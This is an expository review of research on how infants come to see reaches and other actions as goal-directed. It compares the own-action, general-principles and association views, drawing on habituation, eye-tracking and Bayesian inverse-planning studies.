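# How infants come to see a reach as goal-directed, and whether their own actions teach them

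## The reaching experiment and the question it raised

An action is goal-directed when someone performs it to bring something about, as when a person reaches for a cup to pick it up or walks to a door to leave the room. Adults interpret other people's behaviour this way all the time. When they see a hand close on an object, they infer that the person's goal is to act on that object. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) start from this everyday inference in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*. Much of what children learn from others depends on the same ability. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, list early word learning, learning by watching other people, and coming to understand what tools are for.

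Developmental psychologists want to know how early this way of seeing others begins and what it grows out of. Much of the work goes back to Amanda Woodward's *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach* (1998), which reported four studies of a hand and two toys. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in its profile *Amanda L. Woodward*, credits the paper with launching a new field. Six-month-olds in those studies kept track of which toy a hand took, but not which toy a mechanical claw took. Researchers have disagreed ever since about why the infants responded differently to the hand and the claw.

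### Why researchers measure looking

A six-month-old cannot answer questions, and tests that require skilled action are hard to interpret. An infant who fails to search for a hidden toy may not realise that it is still there, or may realise this but be unable to organise the search. During the 1980s researchers therefore developed methods that require infants only to look. These methods built on an earlier observation that infants tend to look longer at new things than at familiar ones. In 1964 the American psychologist Robert Fantz had repeatedly shown infants the same image, each time alongside a new one, and the infants gradually came to prefer the new images.

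Habituation experiments use this preference as a test. An experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly until looking time falls to a set level, usually half the starting level, and then changes something. If the infant starts looking longer again (dishabituation), the infant has presumably noticed the change. Comparing responses to two different changes is more informative. Suppose an infant who has habituated to a red ball then sees a blue ball and a red cube in turn. Longer looking at the cube would suggest that shape mattered more than colour in whatever the infant had stored.

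Researchers describe the result in two ways. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* proposes that infants represent the repeated event, form expectations from it, and look longer at a test event that violates those expectations. Sommerville and colleagues more cautiously describe a stronger "novelty response", which credits the infant with less, since an infant can find something new without having predicted anything else. Both descriptions imply that the infant stored one feature of the event more firmly than another, which is all the reaching experiment requires. Some critics doubt even this, arguing that looking times are too noisy or depend too heavily on superficial features of the display.

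### The two-object reaching task

The infant faces a small curtained stage with two toys side by side. A hand comes in, grasps one of the toys and stays there without moving it. The infant watches the same reach, to the same toy in the same place, trial after trial. Once the infant has habituated, the experimenter switches the toys' positions out of the infant's sight.

The design depends on swapping the toys. Before the swap, "the hand goes left" and "the hand goes to the bear" describe the same event, so the infant's looking can't show which one the infant has taken in. After the swap, they describe different events. In a new-goal trial, the hand takes its old path and reaches the other toy. In a new-path trial, the hand goes to the other side of the stage and grasps the original toy.

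In the new-goal trial, the arm moves exactly as it did before, so the movement is more familiar than in the new-path trial. An infant who had stored the reach as a motion through space should therefore look longer at the new path, while one who had stored it by the toy the hand was reaching for should look longer at the new goal. "Goal encoding" here means representing a reach by its object rather than its path.

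In *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, Guajardo and Woodward (2004) ran the task with seven- and twelve-month-olds. The stage stood about 76 centimetres from the infant and held a white teddy bear and a multicoloured ball, about 25 centimetres apart. The infant could see only the actor's hand and red-sleeved arm. Timing began when the hand touched the toy, and a trial ended when the infant looked away for two consecutive seconds or when 120 seconds had passed. The habituation phase ended when looking on three consecutive trials had dropped below half the average of the early ones, or after 14 trials. The infant then saw the toys in their new positions once, with no reach, before watching three new-goal and three new-path trials in alternation. An observer who could not see the stage and did not know which condition was running held down a key while the infant looked. The experimenters also varied which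 toy the hand took, which side it was on and which kind of test trial came first, so a preference for one toy cannot explain the average results.

In Woodward's original studies, nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the new toy than when her arm took the new path. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern, and a further study found the same result in six-month-olds as in nine-month-olds. The bare-hand groups that Guajardo and Woodward tested later, with 16 infants at each age, show the size of the effect most clearly. The figures are mean looking times per trial, in seconds.

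| Age | First three habituation trials | Last three habituation trials | New-path trials | New-goal trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16.8 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 12 months | 8.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

At both ages the infants looked between two and three seconds longer at the new goal than at the new path. The twelve-month-olds fit the textbook description, since their looking stayed flat when only the path changed and rose when the toy changed. The seven-month-olds looked at the new goal barely longer than they had looked at the last habituation trials, and much of the gap comes from their looking even less on new-path trials. So the evidence for goal encoding lies in the difference between the two test events more than in any large return of attention. A difference of a few seconds in a group of sixteen needs repeating, and other laboratories have repeated this one many times. *Nine-months-old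 infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* calls it the "Woodward-effect". Researchers have since used versions of the task with pointing, poking, gazing and lifting as well as grasping.

The effect does not by itself show that infants understand a reach as goal-directed. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, accepts that infants connect a grasping hand with the grasped object more readily than with the object's location, and that this is useful for seeing the grasp as an attempt to get that object. But he argues that nothing in the experiment shows that infants relate the reach to its result in an "in-order-to" way, with the hand moving as it did so as to obtain the toy. They may simply be telling one end state from another. The lecture series *Origins of Mind* draws a related distinction between an action's target and its goal. If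 someone sets out to kick a football, the football is the target, and the goal is to kick it rather than smash it or sit on it. Only the target varies in the two-object task, so an infant could pass by tracking targets alone. "Goal encoding" is the standard term, but the task directly measures only this weaker ability.

### Rods, claws and the back of a hand

Woodward included comparison conditions to test an even simpler explanation, which doesn't involve goals. Perhaps anything that moves across a stage and stops at a toy draws the infant's attention to that toy, so a different toy then looks new. Some of the nine-month-olds saw a rod instead of an arm, of roughly the same dimensions, come in and touch the toy. After the swap, these infants did not show the preference for the new-goal event that the others had shown. Contact and highlighting were much the same in both conditions, so they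 cannot be the whole explanation.

A hand also differs from a rod in that its fingers cover part of the toy and change how it looks. One of the four studies tested whether this visual change could produce the result, and Woodward concluded that it could not. Guajardo and Woodward list an arm-shaped occluder, along with the rod, among the things that did not produce the effect.

Alongside the six-month-olds who saw a human hand grasp the toy, Woodward tested infants who saw a claw, an inanimate object with digits, grasp it. The claw was the closest match to the hand because it closed on the toy in roughly the same way. Infants who watched the hand singled out the new goal, but those who watched the claw did not. Woodward concluded that young infants already distinguish human action from the motion of objects when they reason about what they see.

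It is less obvious which difference between the hand and the claw produced the result. Guajardo and Woodward note that the human and inanimate actors in the 1998 studies differed in many respects at once, including whether the motion was biological. A claw also has no skin, infants have seen thousands of hands but probably no claws, and no infant has ever used a claw to pick something up. Any of these differences might explain the result, or the strange device might have distracted infants from the rest of the scene. The claw condition also gave a null result, which means that infants showed no preference under those particular circumstances. Later experimenters did get infants to encode goals for claws and even for boxes by changing how these objects behaved.

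Woodward (1999), in *Infants' ability to distinguish between purposeful and nonpurposeful behaviors*, compared an ordinary grasp with a behaviour that did not seem goal-directed, in which the actor let the back of her hand drop onto one of the toys. Infants who saw the hand drop did not single out a change of toy. Contact by a human hand was therefore not enough, and the kind of movement mattered as well. When Woodward (2009) later reviewed this line of work, she took the pattern as evidence that repeated contact, or an action's tendency to draw the eye to an object, does not readily explain what infants do.

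The back-of-hand result can also be explained in more than one way. Infants may have judged that the drop served no purpose. Or they may just have been unfamiliar with it, because a grasp usually ends with somebody holding a toy, while a limp hand on a toy usually leads to nothing much. Six-month-olds also grasp things themselves many times a day, whereas resting the back of a hand on a bear is not a recognisable way of getting hold of it.

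### When infants begin to reach

This last point drew attention to what infants can do with their own hands at the ages when they pass and fail the task. Reaching develops slowly. In *The sticky mittens paradigm*, van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) trace its beginnings to fetuses, which at 22 weeks of gestation already move their hands differently depending on where the hand will end up. Newborns slowly extend an arm towards things in front of them, but they coordinate eye and hand poorly. Shortly before they begin to reach properly, infants stare hard at objects they seem to want, mouth at them and push their heads towards them. The first clear goal-directed reaches, in which an infant stretches out an open hand and gets to the toy, usually come between four and six months. By six months infants can reach for a moving object by starting before it comes within range, and at around seven or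 eight months they learn to adjust their grip to the object before the hand arrives.

Goal encoding in the two-object task appears at about the same age, weakly at five months and clearly at six. Sommerville and colleagues did not find it in 16 three-month-olds. The infants watched a bare hand reach for one of two toys, and after the swap they looked for an average of 47.1 seconds at new-path events and 53.9 seconds at new-goal events, a difference well within chance. Sommerville and colleagues concluded that infants of this age do not spontaneously encode the relation between a person and the object of her reach. They may be right, but the averages differ in the same direction as those of older infants, and with standard errors of 12 and 15 seconds, a modest effect could go undetected in a group of this size.

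The match in timing suggested that infants learn what a reach is for by reaching for things and getting them, and then apply this knowledge when they see someone else reach. This explanation also fits the comparison conditions, since six-month-olds have grasped toys with their own hands but have no similar experience with a claw or a rod.

Timing alone is weak evidence that infants' own reaching teaches them to see other people's reaches as goal-directed, because much else changes between three and six months. An infant who has started to reach has also had two or three more months of watching other people reach, and may have learned from that instead. Comparing infants of the same age gives stronger evidence. Kanakogi and Itakura, cited by van den Berg and Gredebäck, found that six-month-olds who could reach and grasp were better than less skilled infants of that age at predicting where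 another person's reach would end. But infants who are ahead in reaching may also be ahead in other ways. As van den Berg and Gredebäck say, most of the known links between early action and the perception of action are descriptive or correlational. To find out whether acting is a cause, researchers have to change what infants can do and see whether their looking changes too. For this reason, Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds Velcro-covered "sticky mittens" that let them pick up toys before they could grasp.

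The underlying question is whether seeing a goal in an action depends on how much the action resembles one's own. Researchers are still studying this, including Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), who investigate in *Exploring infant action processing* what infants' own experience contributes to how they process other people's hand actions. There are three broad, competing answers to the question.

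- The own-action view holds that infants understand other people's goals by way of their own experience of acting.
- The general-principles view holds that infants apply abstract expectations about agents, goals and costs to anything that behaves in a suitable way, whether or not it looks or moves like a person.
- The association view holds that infants' looking reflects learned links between movements, objects and effects, with no concept of a goal behind it.

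## The view that infants understand goals through their own actions

The own-action view is much older than the two-object reaching task. In *Building Intentional Action Knowledge with One's Hands*, Gerson and Woodward (2009) trace it back more than a century, to the psychologists James Mark Baldwin and Jean Piaget. Piaget assumed that all knowledge begins in action. For an infant, as Meltzoff, Williamson and Marshall (2013) put it, "to know an object is to use it". The modern view extends this idea to how infants understand other people.

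A good argument for the view is that infants don't see actions as goal-directed from the start, even though adults grasp, point and use tools in front of them all day. Infants come to understand actions one at a time, and, as with grasping, they begin to understand other actions at about the age they begin to perform them. They begin both to point and to understand pointing at about nine to twelve months, and the same is true of sequences such as pulling a cloth to get the toy on it. Gerson and Woodward suspect that infants learn something from acting that they can't learn from watching, although infants might simply be later both to perform and to understand harder actions.

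Because nearly all infants come to see goals in other people's actions, and do so early, some theorists think the core of the ability is innate. Woodward (2009), in *Infants' Grasp of Others' Intentions*, replies that abilities typical of a species often develop from experience that every young animal reliably has, in many cases because the animal produces the experience itself. Reaching for things would be such an experience.

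People who hold this view disagree about what infants gain from acting, how infants apply it to other people, and how closely the other agent has to resemble the infant.

### Acting as a source of information

In Woodward, Sommerville and Gerson's version, an infant who learns to reach also learns to represent reaching as a relation between a person and the object they act on. At first, this knowledge covers only one kind of action, so learning to grasp would not explain how infants understand pointing. Infants at this stage also represent only how the action is organised (this movement serves to get that toy), without attributing a wish or an intention to anybody. Gerson and Woodward think this limited understanding is enough to explain many findings from the first year.

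The first transfer to other people needs no inference, because the infant uses the same representation to grasp and to perceive someone else's grasp. Unfamiliar actions are harder, and Gerson and Woodward explain them using "structure mapping", the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy. In this theory, a learner compares two cases that look alike, notices a relation they share, and can then find that relation in cases that look different. Loewenstein and Gentner demonstrated this with three-year-olds. The children saw a toy bone hidden in a model room, for example under the bed, and then had to find a bone in the same place in a second room with different-looking furniture. They generally failed, but children who had first seen two nearly identical rooms, with the bone in the same place in both, generally succeeded.

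An infant might extend its understanding in the same way from its own grasp to an odd hand posture, and then to a tool. In *Comparing Me to You* (2011), Gerson found that comparing a familiar action with a new tool-use action made the new action's goal easier to identify. So on this account, a human body helps because a hand is easier than a claw for infants to compare with their own hand, but only the relation between the agent and the object has to match.

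### Meltzoff's "like me" account

Andrew Meltzoff thinks infants carry over more than this. On his account, they represent the acts they perform and the acts they see in a single format, which is not tied to any one sense and relies on a common map of the body. He and Keith Moore reported as evidence that newborns stick out their tongues after seeing an adult do it, although they cannot see their own tongues. Other laboratories have had trouble repeating this result. Meltzoff argues that the shared format lets an infant recognise another person's act as something it does too, and credit that person with the inner state that accompanies the act. Imitation adds to this knowledge, because an infant who copies an act finds out what performing it is like. He thinks infants build up concepts of intention and perception by going back and forth between their own acts and other people's, rather than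 having these concepts at birth.

An experiment with blindfolds illustrates the idea. When a blindfolded adult turns her head towards something, twelve-month-olds tend to look there too, as if she could see it. Fourteen-month-olds do this less. Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks let a group of twelve-month-olds wear a blindfold themselves, and afterwards these infants were less likely to follow a blindfolded adult's head turns. They had apparently learned something about seeing that is hard to learn by watching others. But the experiment concerns perception rather than goals, and the fourteen-month-olds were less likely to follow the head turns even without any training.

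In Meltzoff's account, infants use a map of the body to compare others' actions with their own, so the account seems to require an agent whose parts and movements correspond to the infant's. A claw that opens and closes might just qualify, but a sliding box presumably would not. Unlike Meltzoff, Gerson and Woodward don't think infants have to imitate an action to learn from it, and they doubt that infants carry over mental states from themselves to others from the beginning.

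### Direct matching

The third version came out of neuroscience. Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues found neurons in the motor regions of macaque monkeys that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. These "mirror neurons" suggested that seeing a grasp activates the observer's own motor program for grasping. Because that program is already tied to the outcome it produces, the observer would understand the goal directly. In 1998 Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman connected this to simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. They proposed that mirroring puts the observer into a state that matches the actor's, and that the observer can use this state to predict the actor's goal.

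On this account, infants need only learn to perform an action to understand its goal when others perform it. Once they have a motor program for grasping, seeing a grasp activates it. In its strict form, the hypothesis therefore requires the closest resemblance between the actor's body and the infant's, because infants must be able to make the movement they see.

Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, review several difficulties with this view. Mirror neurons do not respond to a mimed grasp with no object in it. If they worked out goals by simulating movements, they would have to fire at the mimed grasp before the observer could tell that it had no goal. Some of these neurons also respond when pliers close on an object, including pliers that require a different hand movement. Some researchers have concluded that the motor system matches goals rather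 than movements. This explains the response to pliers but makes it less clear how the observer identifies the goal. Victoria Southgate has proposed that infants first identify the goal from cues in the action, without using the motor system, and only then use the motor system to predict how the agent will reach it.

### Infants who pull cloths

All three versions predict that infants who are better at an action will be better at seeing its goal. Sommerville and Woodward tested this in 2005 with a two-step action, and *Shifting goals* (Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment. A woman pulled one of two cloths towards her and picked up the toy on its far edge. After habituation, the experimenters swapped the toys, and the woman now only grasped a cloth. She grasped either the same cloth, which now held a new toy, or the other cloth, which now held the old toy. Twelve-month-olds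 looked longer when the toy was new, so they had taken the toy to be her goal even when she touched only the cloth.

A control group saw the same movements, but with the toy lying beside the cloth, so pulling the cloth did not bring the toy closer. The woman still pulled the cloth and then took the toy every time, so an infant who had only learned that one event follows the other should have responded in the same way. But these infants did not treat the grasp of the cloth as directed at the toy.

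Ten-month-olds showed no reliable preference as a group, but their responses varied with their own skill at pulling cloths. Those who could do it in an organised way looked longer at the new toy, while those who couldn't looked longer at the new cloth. The less skilled infants seem to have understood the action as an ordinary grasp, with the cloth as its goal, rather than simply being confused.

Infants learning to use a cloth or a tool go through a similar stage themselves, attending first to the cloth or tool and only later to the toy. Gerson and colleagues gave 48 eight-month-olds practice at pulling a cloth, then looked for a parallel change in how they saw a woman do it. They scored an infant's pull as planful if the infant kept its eyes on the toy, pulled in one continuous movement, and touched or took the toy within three seconds. How well the infants did was again related to whether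 they later saw the woman's action as directed at the cloth or the toy.

These correlations fit the own-action view well, but better attention to the toy could also explain both the skilled pulling and the pattern of looking. Woodward notes a similar link for pointing. Among nine-month-olds, only those who point at objects themselves understand other people's points as directed at objects.

### Grasping skill and prediction

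A more demanding test is whether infants who are better at a particular action also understand that action better. Kanakogi and Itakura (2011), in *Developmental correspondence between action prediction and motor ability in early infancy*, compared 12 infants at each of four ages (four, six, eight and ten months) with 12 adults. Everyone watched videos in which a hand grasped one of two toys, the back of a hand came to rest on a toy, or a mechanical claw grasped a toy. An eye tracker recorded whether the viewer's gaze reached the toy before the hand or claw did. The infants then had eight chances to grasp a ball with one hand.

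Only one of the twelve four-month-olds could reliably grasp the ball, compared with eleven of twelve in each older group. The four-month-olds' gaze also arrived late in all three videos. The table shows the results for the older infants and the adults and the correlations between infants' grasping skill and how early they looked.

| Video | Infants of 6, 8 and 10 months | Adults | Correlation with grasping skill | Correlation with age held constant |
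|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand grasps toy | looked ahead | looked ahead | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Back of hand rests on toy | arrived at about the same time | looked ahead | 0.44 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Claw grasps toy | arrived late | looked ahead | 0.09 | 0.11 (not significant) |

Kanakogi and Itakura conclude that predicting the goal of an action "requires a corresponding motor ability", and they take this as support for direct matching. Infants begin to predict the goal of an action at about the age when they can perform it. Four-month-olds can predict where a hidden object will reappear, so a general inability to look ahead would not explain a failure to predict goals at that age.

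The correlations don't support such a strong conclusion, because they come from only 31 or 32 infants. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.41 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.67. The difference between 0.41 for the grasp and 0.29 for the back of the hand could easily be chance, so the evidence that skill matters only for the matching action is weak. The adult results are also hard to explain by strict matching, since adults anticipated the claw as readily as the hand. Kanakogi and Itakura suggest that adults can simulate movements unlike their own, or that they draw on experience with tools.

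Later results are mixed. *Looking Ahead* reports a finer match between infants' own grips and the grips they can predict. Six-month-olds, who can grasp with the whole hand, predicted a reach better when they saw a hand shaped for a whole-hand grasp, but only eight- and ten-month-olds did so when it was shaped for a finger-and-thumb grip. However, the six-month-olds in *The impact of salient action effects* did not predict the goal of a human hand, even when its action had a conspicuous effect. Seven-month-olds predicted the goal only when there was such an effect, and eleven-month-olds predicted it without one. The age at which infants start to predict a reach evidently depends on the display as well as on whether they can reach.

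### How would infants know their own goals?

All three versions assume that infants have access to their own goals, which isn't obvious. An infant's first reaches may give it only the feeling of an arm moving, the sight of a hand and a touch on the palm. To find a goal in these sensations, the infant would have to interpret its own movement as aimed at the toy, which is the ability its movements were supposed to teach it. The own-action view would then still need to explain how infants recognize a goal, but in their own reaches instead of other people's. In *Action*, Pacherie raises a related question that philosophers ask about adults: how do I know that I am raising my arm, and does my knowledge differ from what someone could learn by watching me?

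Gerson and Woodward in effect reply that it does differ. Infants don't have to discover their goals by observing themselves, because "agency requires representing the goals of one's actions at some level". An infant learning to reach has to keep adjusting its movements to get to the toy, and it can do this only if its motor control already specifies the toy as the end point. Woodward calls this "tacit knowledge" and proposes that infants use it to understand other people's actions.

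The reply is plausible, but it also requires that infants use the same representation of a goal to control their own reaches and to understand other people's. An infant could represent a goal in a form that helps her control her own arm but doesn't help her understand someone else's goal. Similarly, a thermostat compares the temperature with its own setting, but this doesn't enable it to detect another thermostat's setting.

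The view that infants understand goals through their own actions may not require infants to know that they have goals. *Motor representation in goal ascription* distinguishes the ability to represent an outcome as the goal of an action from a simpler ability to represent just the outcome, through a process that ensures it is in fact the goal. Most infant research concerns the simpler ability, which requires no concept of a goal. This helps the versions of the view that credit infants with the least understanding more than it helps Meltzoff's, in which infants carry over inner states as well as outcomes from their own actions to other people's.

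### What the view predicts

Strict direct matching implies that, however a claw behaves, infants will not encode its goal by matching its movements to their own unless they have experience making such movements. Gerson and Woodward expect a more gradual pattern, in which infants make sense of odd hand postures more readily than inanimate agents, older infants do better than younger ones, and anything that helps infants compare the strange event with an action of their own makes its goal easier to see. Woodward also allows that a separate perceptual system might produce infants' responses to very abstract displays. This makes the prediction hard to refute, since infants' success with a claw could be attributed to either analogy or the other system. The clearest evidence against the analogy explanation would be that infants encode a claw's goal before they have any goal-directed actions of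 their own to compare it with.

The view also predicts that watching an action will not have the same effect as training in it, and that the more infants get out of the training, the more their view of the action will change. The sticky-mittens experiments tested this with three-month-olds. In a similar experiment, ten-month-olds learned to pull in a toy with a cane. Sommerville speculated afterward, in a University of Washington report, *Psychologists show experience may be the best teacher for infants* (2008), that infants "need to be able to perform the tool use sequence themselves" to really understand it.

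A training effect would not by itself show what the infants had learned. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) list three possibilities: a better sense of which events follow which, new conceptual knowledge, or an internal motor model of the action. Direct matching requires the motor model, but the association view could explain an effect that came from learning which events follow which.

The view's riskiest prediction is that untrained three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach, will fail to see the goal of a reach even when experimenters make it as plain as they can. In *Advances in understanding the perception-production link* (2025), Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that it does not support the strong claim that infants must have reached themselves to see the goal of a reach. They maintain that experience of acting still influences how infants perceive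 action. Meltzoff is one of the view's leading proponents, so this is a considerable concession. The weaker claim is also harder to distinguish from rival views, because infants who began with general expectations about agents could also learn from their own actions.

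## The view that infants start from general principles about agents

People who hold the general-principles view think infants' main assumption about agents is that they don't waste effort. This assumption doesn't depend on an agent having a human body, so infants should be able to see goals in the actions of agents that look and move nothing like themselves, whereas such agents should give them trouble if they learn about goals by acting. On the general-principles view, an infant could also see a goal in a reach before she had ever reached for anything herself.

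Supporters of this view disagree about what prompts infants to look for a goal. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think it is the efficiency of the behaviour, whatever produces it. Alan Leslie, Renée Baillargeon and Yuyan Luo think infants must first recognise something as an agent, which switches on a separate system for reasoning about agents' minds.

### The circle that jumps a barrier

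Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used animated circles, which have no faces or limbs. A large circle swelled and shrank, and a small circle did the same. The small circle then moved towards the large one, stopped at a rectangle between them and went back. On its next approach it jumped over the rectangle and came to rest against the large circle, and the two swelled and shrank again. The size of the rectangle varied from trial to trial, but the small circle always kept close to the shortest path over it. Adults who watched described the circles as if they had thoughts and wishes.

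Once the 12-month-olds had habituated, the experimenters removed the rectangle. In some test trials the small circle made the same jump as before, although nothing was in its way, and in others it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump. If they had been responding to novelty, they would have looked longer at the straight path, which they had never seen. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants saw contact with the large circle as the goal and expected the small circle to get there by the best route available.

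To check whether infants just like watching jumps, Gergely and colleagues also showed a control group the same jump during habituation, but with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. At test, these infants looked about equally long at the jump and the straight path. Both groups saw the same test events, so the difference between them must come from what they had seen earlier. The researchers proposed that a circle that jumps for no reason gives infants no basis for predicting what it will do next. But the groups were small, and a small group can easily fail to show a real preference.

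The result also partly addresses Csibra's complaint that the two-object reaching task doesn't test for an "in-order-to" relation, because in this study the infants' response depended on whether the jump was needed to reach the large circle.

### Goals without minds

Gergely and colleagues at first described the infants in their experiment as taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, objected that the experiment showed only that infants attribute a goal. They argued that infants need no idea of belief or rationality to expect a goal-directed thing to adjust when its circumstances change.

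Gergely and Csibra largely accepted the point about beliefs. In their reply, *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (1997), they describe infants as taking a "teleological stance", which comes before any understanding of minds. An infant relates an action (the jump) to a goal state (touching the large circle) and to the constraints of the situation (the rectangle is in the way). The efficiency principle links the three. According to *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998), a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way of reaching that goal within the constraints of reality.

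None of this requires the infant to think about what is in the circle's mind. Csibra and Gergely illustrate this with two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers only to a future state of the world, while "it wanted to be on the other side" refers to the chicken's mental state. The first, simpler explanation works as long as the chicken is right about where the road is. It fails when an agent acts on a false belief or is pretending, and Csibra and Gergely suggest that children come to think about beliefs and desires partly to deal with such cases.

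An infant who knows any two of the action, the goal and the situation should be able to work out the third. In the 1995 experiment, infants knew the goal and the situation and predicted the action. To test whether infants could also infer a goal, Csibra and his colleagues showed 12-month-olds a large ball following a small one. The small ball slipped through a gap between two barriers, the large ball went round, and both left the screen before the large ball caught the small one. When the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still went round than if it went through. In another test, the small ball stopped, and the infants looked longer if the large ball went past it than if it stopped beside it. So they seem to have understood the event as a chase without seeing a capture. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of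 motion events*, reached a similar conclusion in a separate laboratory.

Infants can apparently infer an unseen constraint too. When a screen hid the ground beneath a jumping agent, 12-month-olds looked longer if the screen was then removed to show no obstacle. Nine-month-olds did not show the same patterns in these experiments, where part of the event was out of view, so infants may learn to infer a missing element later than they learn to predict an action when they can see everything.

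A simpler explanation of all these results is that infants expect things to take the shortest path. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, reply that a path can only be the shortest one *to* somewhere, so the rule already includes a goal. They add that infants also count the steps in an action, and prefer a longer detour if the short route means squeezing through a narrow opening. These rough estimates of effort can mislead infants, who sometimes expect a person to make a physically impossible movement because it would be more direct. That mistake is hard to explain by strict direct matching, since infants can't have a motor program for a movement no human body can make.

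### How early the expectation appears, and how strong it is

Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, repeated the experiment and got the same result with nine- and 12-month-olds, but not with six-month-olds. They also removed signs that the small ball moved by itself. The ball was already in the air when infants first saw it, so they could not tell whether somebody had thrown it. Csibra later found the effect at six and a half months with a box that went round an obstacle, as long as the box sometimes went left and sometimes right. Other researchers have reported that infants of about three months expect reaches to be efficient.

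*Teleological Stance*, a student thesis (Wik, 2021), combined 53 experimental and control conditions from 15 papers, with 1,020 infants aged three to 15 months. In the 36 conditions where the agent had first acted efficiently, infants later looked longer at the inefficient action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. In the 17 control conditions, the difference was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The lack of a preference in the original control group is therefore less likely to be due to small samples. If the straight path had seemed new to those infants, the combined data should have shown longer looking at it.

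| Age | Average effect (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 0.19 | 0.158 |
| 6–7 months | 0.57 | 0.042 |
| 8–10 months | 0.32 | below 0.001 |
| 12–14 months | 0.83 | below 0.001 |

The effect is clear in the oldest infants and uncertain in the youngest, but it doesn't grow steadily in between, and results varied a good deal between studies. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which often happens when small studies with null results go unpublished, so the true average may be below 0.43. Wik thinks the figure is a good estimate because the thesis also includes conditions designed to weaken the effect, but the two influences may not cancel out.

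### Working backwards from an action to a goal

The efficiency principle is an all-or-nothing rule, whereas real agents are often a little wasteful. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned it into a matter of probability. An agent that plans goes from a goal to an action, and an observer has to go the other way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the method:

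P(goal | action, situation) ∝ P(action | goal, situation) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal, given what the agent did and the situation it was in. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, the observer asks how likely an agent with that goal would be to act this way, and multiplies the answer by how likely the goal was to begin with. The efficiency principle enters through the first of these terms, which falls as the action becomes more costly. If the agent chooses among whole paths, a simple version is:

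P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(−b × cost)

Here b measures how strictly the agent avoids unnecessary effort. Suppose b is 0.5, the straight path to the large circle takes 10 units of effort, and the jump takes 14. The straight path is then about 7.4 times as likely as the jump (exp(−5) ÷ exp(−7) = exp(2)). If there are no other paths, an agent whose only goal is to reach the large circle will jump needlessly about 12 per cent of the time. If b were 0.1, the straight path would be only 1.5 times as likely as the jump, and a needless jump would hardly be surprising.

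The formula also suggests why the control infants looked equally long at the two test paths. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, ran a model of this type on displays much like those of 1995. The goal of reaching the large circle explains a jump over a barrier well enough, but each jump made without a barrier is evidence for a more complicated goal, such as reaching the circle by way of a particular point in the air. With the numbers above, if the complicated goal makes the jump certain, each needless jump multiplies the odds in favour of that goal by about 8.4. The model starts out favouring simple goals, but after displays with needless jumps it rated the curved and straight test paths as about equally likely, which matches the infants' looking times.

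To get finer measurements than infants can provide, Baker and colleagues tested 16 adults, who watched a mouse run to some cheese in a simple maze. When the mouse kept passing through the same unmarked spot, the adults became more confident with each run that it would do so again from a new starting point. They were weighing evidence rather than applying a rule once. For infants, the match with the model is only qualitative so far. A model with exact probabilities and a rough expectation that agents save effort usually lead to the same prediction about which event infants will look at longer.

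Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe the same kind of reasoning in terms of rewards as well as costs, with an agent choosing whatever gives it the most reward after subtracting the effort. This version also applies to the two-object reaching task. The two toys are about equally easy to reach, so a person who takes the bear every time presumably prefers it. It is unclear whether infants reason in such a unified way. Liu (2021) lists evidence that they track agents' goals, costs, physical limits and points of view in the first year, but leaves open whether these form one coherent theory.

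### Recognising agents first

In *Psychological reasoning in infancy* (2016), Baillargeon, Scott and Bian argue that humans are born with a system for explaining agents' actions by their mental states. Its basic assumption is that agents act rationally, which means that they act efficiently and also consistently, in line with what they want and know. They explain the two-object task by consistency, arguing that infants who see a person keep choosing one toy over another infer that she likes it better and expect her to choose it again. In support, they point out that infants form no such expectation if the second toy appears only at test, so that the earlier reaches involved no choice.

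But infants can apparently infer a goal without seeing an agent choose between objects. Csibra and Gergely cite studies in which infants inferred a goal from an agent's efficient route to an object and used it to predict which of two objects the agent would choose later. So infants may arrive at the same idea of a goal from several kinds of evidence.

On the agent-detection account, infants will do none of this for an object they don't take to be an agent. Leslie and others originally thought that moving by itself was enough to mark something as an agent. Baillargeon and colleagues now think infants look for signs that a thing controls when and how it acts. Researchers use the term "agency cues" for features of behaviour that mark a thing as an agent whatever it looks like. In one set of experiments, Susan Johnson and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a green, fuzzy oval that moved up to one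 of two objects. Infants treated the oval as preferring one object only if it had first held a "conversation" with the experimenter, who spoke English while it answered in beeps. They did not do so if the oval beeped at a silent experimenter or the experimenter talked to a silent oval.

Other evidence also suggests that infants distinguish agency from mere self-propulsion. Eight-month-olds looked longer when an object turned out to be hollow if it had both moved by itself and behaved like an agent, but not if it had done only one of these.

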